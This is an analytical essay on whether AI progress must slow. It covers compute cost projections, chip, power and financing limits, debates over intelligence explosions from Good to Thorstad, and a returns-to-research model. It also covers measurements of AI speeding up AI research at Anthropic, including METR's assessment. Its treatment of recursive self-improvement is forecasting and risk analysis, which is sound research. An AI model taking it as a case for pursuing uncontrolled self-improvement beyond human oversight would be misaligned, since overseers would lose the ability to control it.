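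Two months later, in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) estimated how long spending could sustain the trend. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and supposed that the US government might spend at most $200 billion, about 1% of GDP, on one experiment. If the trend continued, costs would reach that limit in five to six years. A technology company that could spend at most $20 billion would reach its limit in about four. Even if new hardware made compute a thousand times cheaper, the trend would last only three or four years longer.

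Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* (revised in 2019), concluded that AI progress should slow down fairly soon, at a disappointing level. Garfinkel reasoned that if compute had been growing faster than people realised, each unit of it had contributed less to progress than they thought, and the growth would end sooner.

In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) projected what the largest training run would cost if compute use kept growing at its past rate. At a constant price of compute, the run would cost $450 million at the end of 2021, about $450 billion in October 2024 and more than US GDP in June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, that last point would be delayed only until May 2027. They also projected that by December 2025, a single run would need every AI chip in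 every data centre for three years.

Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it hadn't already. They were right, but the trend broke long before money ran out. GPT-3, released in 2020, used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017, and less than a fifth of the amount projected from the trend. It probably cost about $4.6 million. Had the trend continued, a training run in 2024 would have cost hundreds of billions of dollars. According to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected leading developers to spend close to a billion dollars on one that year.

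Compute kept growing at the lower rate given earlier, about fivefold a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months, by Epoch AI's estimate. Lohn and Musser had expected compute to keep growing, but more slowly. That prediction held up much better than their other one, that future progress would depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute.

### What a better image classifier would cost

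In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) estimated how much compute it would take to reach particular scores. They collected 1,058 papers and fitted curves relating error to compute. Theory suggested that halving the error would take at least 2^4, or 16, times the compute. The hardware that researchers had used for image classification implied an exponent of about 14 instead of 4, so halving the error would take about 16,000 times the compute.

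The best classifier on ImageNet then had an error rate of 11.5%. Under the optimistic projection, cutting that to 5% would take 100,000 times the compute and raise the cost from about $1 million to $100 billion. A different curve that fitted the data about equally well put the cost at $10^19. The data clearly showed that progress had been expensive, but they were not enough to determine the cost of reaching error rates far below those already achieved.

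Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay such sums. They argued that progress "along current lines" was becoming unsustainable and that researchers would need much more efficient methods. Nobody has spent close to $100 billion on an image classifier, so the estimate remains untested. But the methods did change. NoisyStudent, the record holder in their data, had trained on about 1,000 of Google's AI processors for six days. By early 2022, according to Lohn and Musser, the best image classifier needed 512 processors for two days, about a sixth of the processor time, though the processors may have differed.

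Thompson and colleagues had also estimated that three years of better algorithms had the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, algorithms alone would provide the missing factor of 100,000 in 15 years. If chips also improved at the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2023, it would take about ten years at the original budget of $1 million. Both estimates assume that better algorithms help as much at the frontier as elsewhere, which Thompson and colleagues doubted.

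### One projection under five assumptions

Suppose the largest training run cost $10 million in 2020 and nobody will ever pay more than $200 billion for one. In the cases where prices fall, the table uses chip performance per dollar that grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, which is Epoch AI's figure for the period since 2023.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in compute per dollar | Yearly growth in cost | Years until the limit |
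|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 times | none | 11.5 times | 4.1 |
| 11.5 times | 1.49 times | 7.7 times | 4.8 |
| 5 times | none | 5 times | 6.2 |
| 5 times | 1.49 times | 3.4 times | 8.2 |
| 2.3 times, with algorithms making up the rest of 5 | 1.49 times | 1.6 times | 22 |

Cheaper chips delay the limit by nine months on OpenAI's trend and by two years on the slower one. Together, cheaper chips and the slower trend double the time available, moving the date from 2024 to 2028. The fourth row is close to what happened, since Epoch AI finds that training costs have grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year.

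The last row uses Thompson and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress. It shows how long developers could continue if they wanted only as much progress as a fivefold yearly increase in compute alone would bring. In practice, they increased compute fivefold each year and also used better algorithms, so they progressed faster and moved closer to the spending limit.

### A trillion dollars for a coding test

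*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), another CSET report, used a curve from OpenAI's GPT-4 report that related training compute to success on a set of programming problems, and converted the compute into dollars. If GPT-4 cost $100 million to train, a $10 million model would solve about 64% of the problems, a $100 million model about 74%, and a trillion-dollar model just over 91%.

This may well be correct as a description of scaling alone. But Lohn pointed out that a version of GPT-4 adapted for programming already held the record on the test, at 94.4%. Adapting the existing model had therefore produced a higher score than the one projected for 10,000 times the training budget. The projection assumes no change in how the model is used, and developers had changed that before the report came out.

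Lohn also observed that the gaps between successive GPT models had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. GPT-5 arrived about 880 days after GPT-4, rather than the 2,000 days another doubling would have implied. GPT-5 also probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so release dates were a poor guide to how much additional compute could still improve models.

### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

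Forecasts that efficiency will stop improving often rest on the history of computer chips. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, is a separate regularity about power. A transistor's power use is roughly proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency

If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor of 1.4 and lower its voltage by the same factor, it takes half the area, uses half the power and switches 1.4 times faster, so the chip gets faster without getting hotter. This stopped working around 2005 because transistors leaked too much current at lower voltages. Without the voltage cut, the same shrink and speedup double the heat from each square millimetre.

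That limit was real, and processor speeds no longer rose as they had before. Transistor counts kept growing until at least 2020, partly because manufacturers made bigger chips, although many people concluded that Moore's law was ending too, according to the Mercatus Center. The industry needed more and more researchers to keep up the pace. Designers used the extra transistors to do more calculations in parallel, which suits neural networks well.

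Later warnings also had some basis. In a 2022 study of chess, weather forecasting and other fields, Thompson and colleagues argued that if computers stopped getting cheaper, the cost of each gain would rise as steeply as the compute it required. Lohn and Musser found that, at the same numerical precision, Nvidia's leading 2020 chip did only 5% more calculations per dollar than its 2017 chip. Much of the improvement in training speed came from using less precise numbers, and they thought this method was close to its limit.

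Performance per dollar improves in bursts, so a pause can easily be mistaken for the end of improvement. Epoch AI reports that it was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to dominate new spending.

### Time and chips

The earliest foreseeable physical limit is the length of a training run. Epoch AI finds that leading runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. On current trends, leading runs would reach that length around 2027, with a 90% range from 2025 to 2029. If nothing else changed, training compute would then grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5.

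Developers could compensate by using more chips, but the supply is growing more slowly than training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Training runs can outgrow the supply for a while by taking a larger share of it, and there is still room for this because frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Once their share stops rising, a tenfold increase in training compute would take about 30 months instead of 17.

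### Power and construction

Power looks more like a constraint for around 2030. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest sites are approaching a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million US homes. If the trend continues, the record will be about 13 gigawatts at the start of 2030. Epoch AI expects the largest training runs that year to draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts. The Information reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of a gigawatt of capacity at up to $50 billion. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the equipment for one of those runs would cost $200 billion to $800 billion. Developers could use that equipment again, so the run itself would cost much less.

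Construction times could delay the growth of computing power without stopping it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and seeing what it earns. Buying chips takes about six months, but building a new advanced chip factory takes four or five years. At OpenAI's rate of growth, a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

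According to the essay, however, builders may move faster, as xAI did when it built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. So far, there has been little sign of a slowdown at the largest sites. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

### The budget

Carey's $20 billion limit for private companies now looks too low, at least for equipment. The largest AI developers are planning infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026). A company can spread that cost over many training runs and paying customers. Investors will also provide more money if they expect future models to earn more, so the budget limit depends partly on how useful people expect AI to become.

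Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. If the computing power of chips sold keeps growing 2.5 times a year and performance per dollar 1.49 times, spending on chips must grow about 1.7 times a year. If total AI spending grew at the same rate, it would reach nearly $5 trillion in three years. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. Further growth would then depend more on outside money or cash reserves.

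The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warned that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", making stress in one part of the financial system more likely to spread. According to Bank figures reported in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the large cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, and their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. The Bank expects AI businesses to need still more financing in 2027.

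People close to the industry disagree about how near this limit is. In August 2026, Epoch AI cited Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for leading developers. The Information described capital as the main bottleneck in its report on a panel of executives from smaller companies that rent out computing power. Both could be right, since investors may trust a leading developer more than its suppliers.

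Money could run short sooner than power or factory space, and with less warning. The Bank said the companies' commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. That could happen in 2027 or not at all, and there is no trend for estimating the date, as there is for the limit on training time.

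## Arguments that self-improving AI must slow down

AI could also improve without more money or chips if AI systems took over the research and found better software for existing chips. Each improvement would then help produce the next. Sceptics reply that this process has diminishing returns, like everything else, and would soon slow down.

### Good's claim

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic case for a self-improvement loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design an even better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he had already predicted an explosion once a machine was capable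 enough to work on its own successor.

Even if machines can design more intelligent machines, an intelligence explosion isn't guaranteed, because each improvement might be smaller than the last. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers identified the missing premise, which he called the proportionality thesis. It states that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations produce a hundredfold gain.

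Chalmers also described how the thesis could fail. Successive generations might improve by 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, for a total gain of no more than about 21%. Progress could also slow drastically without reaching a plateau. If the gains were 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, the total improvement would have no upper limit, but a hundredfold improvement would take about 6 × 10^19 generations.

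Chalmers thought the thesis plausible because small differences in design ability between people seem to make a large difference to what they design. He compared Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person. Thorstad (2024) objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He adds that intelligence is not the same as skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent and still unable to design a computer.

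Whether the thesis holds also depends on how we measure intelligence. Chalmers conceded that if it holds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first.

### If designing machines is like chess

Ed Felten's argument from chess, published in 2018 on the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, depends on such a choice of scale. Over more than 30 years, computing power and the performance of chess algorithms both grew exponentially, while the Elo ratings of the best programs rose in nearly a straight line. If designing machines works the same way, a machine's skill as a designer grows only as the logarithm of its intelligence, I. Felten therefore supposed that

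dI/dt ∝ log(I)

which makes intelligence grow roughly as T·log(T), where T is time. Between T = 10 and T = 1,000, it rises about 300-fold, compared with 100-fold for a straight line. That is hardly an explosion.

The mathematics is right, but the equation assumes that a designer of constant skill adds a constant amount of intelligence each year. In chess, people whose own intelligence hardly changed kept multiplying the performance of their algorithms. If a designer of constant skill adds a constant percentage instead, the equation becomes

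dI/dt ∝ I·log(I)

and the growth rate rises as the machine improves. This second version is no better as a forecast, because it ignores the growing difficulty of finding improvements. But it shows that the same chess record can support either near-linear growth or an explosion.

Felten wrote that we can't know whether designing machines is like chess, though he found it very plausible. He concluded, correctly, that the possibility casts real doubt on Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

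He considered this a question for computational complexity theory, which studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Ramez Naam, the critic of time horizons mentioned earlier, had used the theory more directly, supposing that the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only √2 times as intelligent as the team, or about 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that the AI could do better by copying itself.

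Gwern also explains why complexity bounds are a poor guide to practical advantage. Many concern exact solutions to the hardest cases, but an approximate answer is usually good enough. Finding the shortest route through a large set of cities is hard, for example, but researchers have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. The bounds also don't account for how fast a machine runs or how many machines its owner can afford.

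Small advantages can also accumulate. Gwern calculated that the 2016 version of the chess program Komodo would score about 94% per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and would win about 99.8% of five-game matches, even though neither can search chess to the end. This is a good reply to the claim that complexity makes a large advantage impossible, but it doesn't show how quickly an AI would gain one.

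### Surroundings and the pace of science

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He said intelligence is always skill at particular problems in particular surroundings. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had little to learn from. He also pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. Chollet concluded that nobody could increase intelligence without limit by improving only the brain.

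Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world is far more orderly than a world picked at random from all possible ones. After a coin has landed heads a thousand times in a row, it makes sense to expect heads again, though this would be no better than guessing if every sequence were equally likely.

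He also denied that the range of human ability shows what is possible. Even the mathematician John von Neumann did not have a brain 100 times the usual size or think a million times faster than other people. He also cited AlphaGo Zero's rapid rise past the best human players. Go is a favourable case for his argument, though, because an AI doing AI research would have to run real experiments instead of quick games.

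Chollet's argument about science is stronger. Science is already a self-improving system, because each discovery gives scientists better tools and knowledge for the next. The number of scientists and their computing power have both grown exponentially, but Chollet thinks progress has been only linear. He had modeled this in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). In the model, a new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each of which has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time with 100 points of effort each, and choose the discoveries that give them the most impact. On average, the first researcher achieves 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

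Chollet then supposed that the value of discoveries by an AI studying AI would decline exponentially, with each worth a fixed fraction of the one before. Its rate of progress would eventually fall towards zero unless its computing resources grew exponentially. But his simulation doesn't clearly support a fixed fraction. The impact fell from 801 for the first researcher to 310 for the second, so a fixed fraction would give about 120 for the third. The simulation produced about twice that. The eventual fall towards zero also follows from his assumption that the pool of discoveries is finite. Chollet acknowledged that an infinite pool would make progress proportional to effort, and that a large one could allow exponential progress at first.

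It is also hard to test whether scientific progress has been linear. Chollet judged that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous 50 years, but there is no unit for measuring such advances. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science, blaming bureaucracy, but pointed out that the world economy, which also reinvests its output, has grown exponentially.

Even if Chollet is right about the past, his analogy leaves out the most important part of Good's loop. Unlike a discovery in physics, a discovery that makes AI cheaper to run could immediately increase the number of AIs doing research.

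### Bottlenecks

In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, Chollet called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing", but said that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

Thorstad makes this precise with a rule that he credits to Aghion and colleagues. If a share f of the work runs s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

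1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If nine-tenths of the work runs 100 times faster, the whole process runs 9.2 times faster. The total speedup can't exceed tenfold, however fast that nine-tenths becomes.

The rule is simple arithmetic, but it doesn't show that a bottleneck would prevent dramatic progress. If 10% of the work can't be sped up, research could still go up to ten times faster, which would fit ten years of research into one. If that share is only 1%, the limit rises to a hundredfold.

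In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guessed that making AI researchers' brains 1,000 times faster might speed up progress only 50-fold, and that making their computers 1,000 times faster would speed it up at most fivefold. By the formula, the first guess implies that about 2% of the work does not depend on how fast researchers think, and the second that at least 20% does not depend on how fast their computers run. These figures matter a great deal, but he offered no measurements to support them.

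Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines two likely bottlenecks for AI that does its own research on a fixed stock of chips. The chips limit how many experiments the AI can run at once, and training each new model could take months. Forethought expects both to slow progress but not necessarily to stop it from accelerating, because better algorithms also make experiments and training runs more efficient, which would ease both bottlenecks.

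### Harder ideas and physical limits

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back. People catch the easy fish first, and each later catch takes longer. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. His main example from computing is chips, where Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

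Thorstad accepts that AI researchers might have better memories and learn faster than people, which would help with one cause of falling productivity, the growing amount that a researcher has to know. But he argues that they would still run out of easy ideas, because that depletion comes from the problem itself. Even a slow decline in productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

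He also points to physical limits. The transistors in the best chips, for example, are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Chalmers agreed that physics must impose some limit on intelligence, but saw little reason to think that human brains are close to it. Software can also improve without better chips, so the limits on transistors are weak evidence that software progress must slow down.

Thorstad's last argument is that performance grows more slowly than hardware. Transistor counts on leading chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites the five-field study by Thompson and colleagues described earlier. This is a strong objection to the view that intelligence grows in proportion to computing power.

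### What evolution needed

A more extreme version of that argument is that each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying the hardware by the same factor. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) describes how self-improvement would then stall. If an amount of work w produces an improvement of log(w), adding that improvement to the next round of work produces log(w + log(w)). Starting from 1,000 units of work, the improvement rises only from 6.908 in the first round to 6.915 in the second.

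Yudkowsky argues that human evolution contradicts the general rule that each gain in intelligence is harder than the last. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees', and our ancestors developed language, tools and science mostly because their brains became better organised. The fossil record also doesn't show each step taking longer than the one before. The step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the next, to *Homo sapiens*, took about 1.8 million.

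He also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. If extra thinking had quickly stopped being useful, brains would have shrunk as they became more efficient, saving energy. They grew instead, which suggests that additional brain tissue was still worth the energy it used.

The evidence is enough to reject the claim that useful gains in intelligence always require exponentially more hardware, but it is much weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky acknowledges that natural selection may have acted more strongly on brains over time, so the later steps could have taken more selection than their duration suggests. Language also let people accumulate knowledge, which makes it hard to tell how much of human success came from better individual brains. And natural selection didn't get better at producing brains as the brains improved, so human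 evolution had no equivalent of Good's loop.

### When research effort grows with the software

Falling research productivity doesn't have to slow progress if the amount of research grows, as it did in the chip industry. In some models of economic growth, growth accelerates even though ideas get steadily harder to find, because research effort grows faster still. Thorstad himself notes that many arguments for an intelligence explosion already include falling research productivity.

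A simple model shows what the outcome depends on. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets from a given chip, and let R be the amount of research effort. Then suppose that

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ describes how much research speeds up when effort increases. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays fixed, each doubling of A takes 41% longer than the one before.

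Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate becomes

growth rate of A ∝ A^λ · A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

These researchers only have to become cheaper to run, not more intelligent, so most of the dispute about how to measure intelligence doesn't affect the model.

The time needed to double A is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Doublings get shorter if λ is larger than β, and longer if it is smaller. The ratio

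r = λ/β

is called the returns to software research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, and the threshold for acceleration is r = 1. The table compares two cases with β = 0.5, and assumes that the first doubling takes six months in both.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Growth rate proportional to | A^0.1 | A^(−0.15) |
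| Extra effort needed to keep the same pace after a doubling | 78% | 169% |
| Extra effort that the AI supplies | 100% | 100% |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 93% | 111% |
| Time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | 26 months | 37 months |
| Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 45 months | 100 months |
| Time for 20 doublings (about a million-fold) | 67 months | 32 years |

Ideas get harder to find in both columns. Progress accelerates when r is 1.2 because the AI adds more effort than the harder ideas require, and slows when r is 0.7 because it adds too little. Even at 0.7, A rises roughly as the 6.7th power of time, far faster than the near-linear growth Felten forecast. Growth that slow would require β to exceed λ by about 1.

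Thorstad's semiconductor example shows that an 18-fold fall in research productivity is compatible with returns well above the threshold. Transistor density doubled about 21 times while research effort rose 18-fold, so each doubling needed only about 14% more effort than the one before, which implies an r of roughly 5. Chip research didn't grow explosively, because it was done by people, whose numbers grew slowly. Chips and AI software may differ greatly, so the example is weak evidence about r for AI.

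The disagreement is therefore about whether β is larger or smaller than λ. General reasoning can establish that β is above zero, meaning that ideas get harder to find, but not how it compares with λ. Settling that takes detailed knowledge, as Yudkowsky illustrates with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction could sustain itself only if each neutron led to more than one new neutron on average. Enrico Fermi calculated that the reactor would pass this threshold between its 56th and 57th layers, and it did, with an average of just 1.0006. He could predict this so precisely because he understood how neutrons and uranium atoms behave. Good and his critics had no comparable knowledge of AI research, although researchers have since tried to estimate r from data.

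### How far the growth would run

An r above 1 can't last forever. With r at 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, the formula gives infinitely good software after about seven and a half years, which is impossible. Software can only get so good on a fixed number of chips, because every task needs at least some computation. Thorstad's objection to the Turing example also applies here, since an r measured over one range may be different after several more doublings.

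He illustrates the danger with world population, which grew faster than exponentially for much of the twentieth century. In a well-known model from 1960, this trend led to an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations later projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Gwern points out that growth toward a finite ceiling still matters, because improvement that stops well above human ability would have enormous consequences. The height of the ceiling can matter more than whether r is above 1. If progress with r at 1.2 stopped after an eightfold improvement, it would last 17 months, and the last doubling would take about five months instead of six. With r at 0.7 and a ceiling a thousand times the starting level, the software would reach an eightfold improvement after about 20 months and keep improving for years.

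## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Nobody can yet test the self-improvement model directly, because people still lead most AI research. But researchers have estimated r from the record of human research, and several groups have measured how much AI helps AI researchers. Evidence that AI helps researchers today is not enough to predict an explosion, because the speed-up might not lead to further speed-ups, or might do so for only a few doublings.

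### Estimating r from human research

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast the research effort behind them has grown. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho did this for several fields in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), and Forethought lists the central estimates. The last column follows from the definition of r.

| Field | r | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last |
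|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 2.4 times |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 | 1.9 times |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.6 times |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | 1.5 times |
| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic puzzle) | 3.5 | 1.2 times |

The estimates for every field except chess are above 1, the threshold for accelerating progress, but they are very uncertain. For image recognition, the field most relevant to modern AI, the 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4. That estimate is also based on the number of researchers as a measure of research effort, though their average ability may have changed as the field grew.

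Eth and Davidson, who wrote the Forethought report, adjusted these figures for AI in general. They thought that improvements made after training, such as better prompting, might as much as double r, and that new abilities might double it again. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed chips, because computing power had grown along with the number of researchers and may explain part of the progress. Bigger computers had also let researchers work at new scales, where the easy discoveries were still to be made. At an r of 0.5, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, and at 2 it would take about 30% less time. The adjustments were guesses, and the final range includes both slowing and accelerating progress.

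The measurements of software progress are also weak. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It adds that most of the progress may come from better data, and that much of the measured gain may come from a few innovations that help more at larger scales. A company with a fixed number of chips could not count on more gains from such innovations.

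### Ideas without experiments

Chips matter partly because researchers need them to test ideas. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose a company's research depends equally on labour and experiments, and AI gives the company 100 times as much labour but no extra experiments.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output |
|---|---|
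| 0 (every idea needs its own experiment) | Unchanged |
| 0.5 | 2 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much |
| 2.58 | 35 times as much |

If the elasticity is below 1, output has a ceiling no matter how much labour the company adds. At 0.5, the ceiling is twice the starting level, so the company has almost reached it. At 1 or above, there is no ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If computing can easily replace researchers, the companies should have shifted strongly towards it, and they did. The estimated elasticity was 2.58.

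Whitfill and Wu then measured experiments by how many near-frontier training runs a company could do with its research compute. Each run needed more compute as the leading models grew. With this measure, the estimate was −0.10. Economic theory doesn't allow a negative value, but zero is well within the margin of error. So, depending on how experiments are counted, the same records suggest either that labour can easily replace experiments or that it can hardly replace them at all.

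They preferred the second version but did not put much weight on it. They had no data on research compute, so they assumed it was a fixed multiple of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments almost constant, so the second estimate could be badly wrong.

Better software could still ease this bottleneck by reducing the compute each experiment needs. But if useful experiments must be close to the scale of frontier models, and those models grow with every gain in efficiency, the same chips will never run more of these experiments.

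### Developers who felt faster

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR had 16 developers do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

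The result applied to the tools of early 2025 and to developers working on familiar code, who may have little to gain from an assistant. METR started a larger trial with newer tools that August, but then lost confidence in it. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* explains that many more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. A trial will understate the gain if the people who gain most from AI stay away. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour and could not reliably time some of the work. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that newer models probably speed developers up.

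Surveys don't require finding people who will work without AI, but they depend on people judging themselves correctly. In a survey from METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. People can finish tasks much faster without producing much more value if many of the extra tasks were hardly worth doing. Respondents also estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time when METR's trial found that AI slowed developers down. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates.

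Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the report and objected that the survey provided little information about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed.

Productivity multiples also depend on how they are defined. Anthropic had suggested that its Mythos model made employees about four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that, on one straightforward reading, Anthropic would have to value AI help as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast, in meetings as well as at their computers. He thought this very unlikely.

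### Counting Claude's work

Companies can count code more easily than they can measure productivity. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

Anthropic had earlier put the increase at 8 times for the second quarter, compared with 2021–2024. A July note from METR (2026) works out what that might mean for research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and coding and other work can partly replace each other (an elasticity of 1). Eight times as much code then raises a researcher's total output by a factor of

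8^0.5 = 2.83

Kwa's note finds a gain of more than twofold under every model it considers, but assumes that each line of code is worth as much as before. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree. One reader replied that their team could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

The same formula would give a gain of 6.7 times for the third-quarter figure. The two figures have different baselines, but research output is unlikely to have more than doubled in one quarter. The increase probably reflects people writing more code because it now takes almost no effort.

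In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027.

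A 26% share is too small to double the pace of research by itself. Under the bottleneck rule, the whole process would run only 1.35 times faster even if that work took no time. Any larger gain must come from AI helping with the work that people still lead.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In August 2026, METR began examining progress inside Anthropic instead of relying on employees' reports of their own productivity. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

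The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate the change, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

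The scores of unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and then returned to its earlier pace. Mowshowitz notes that someone could argue this from public models alone. The scores also surprised some well-informed people, including Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI help, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

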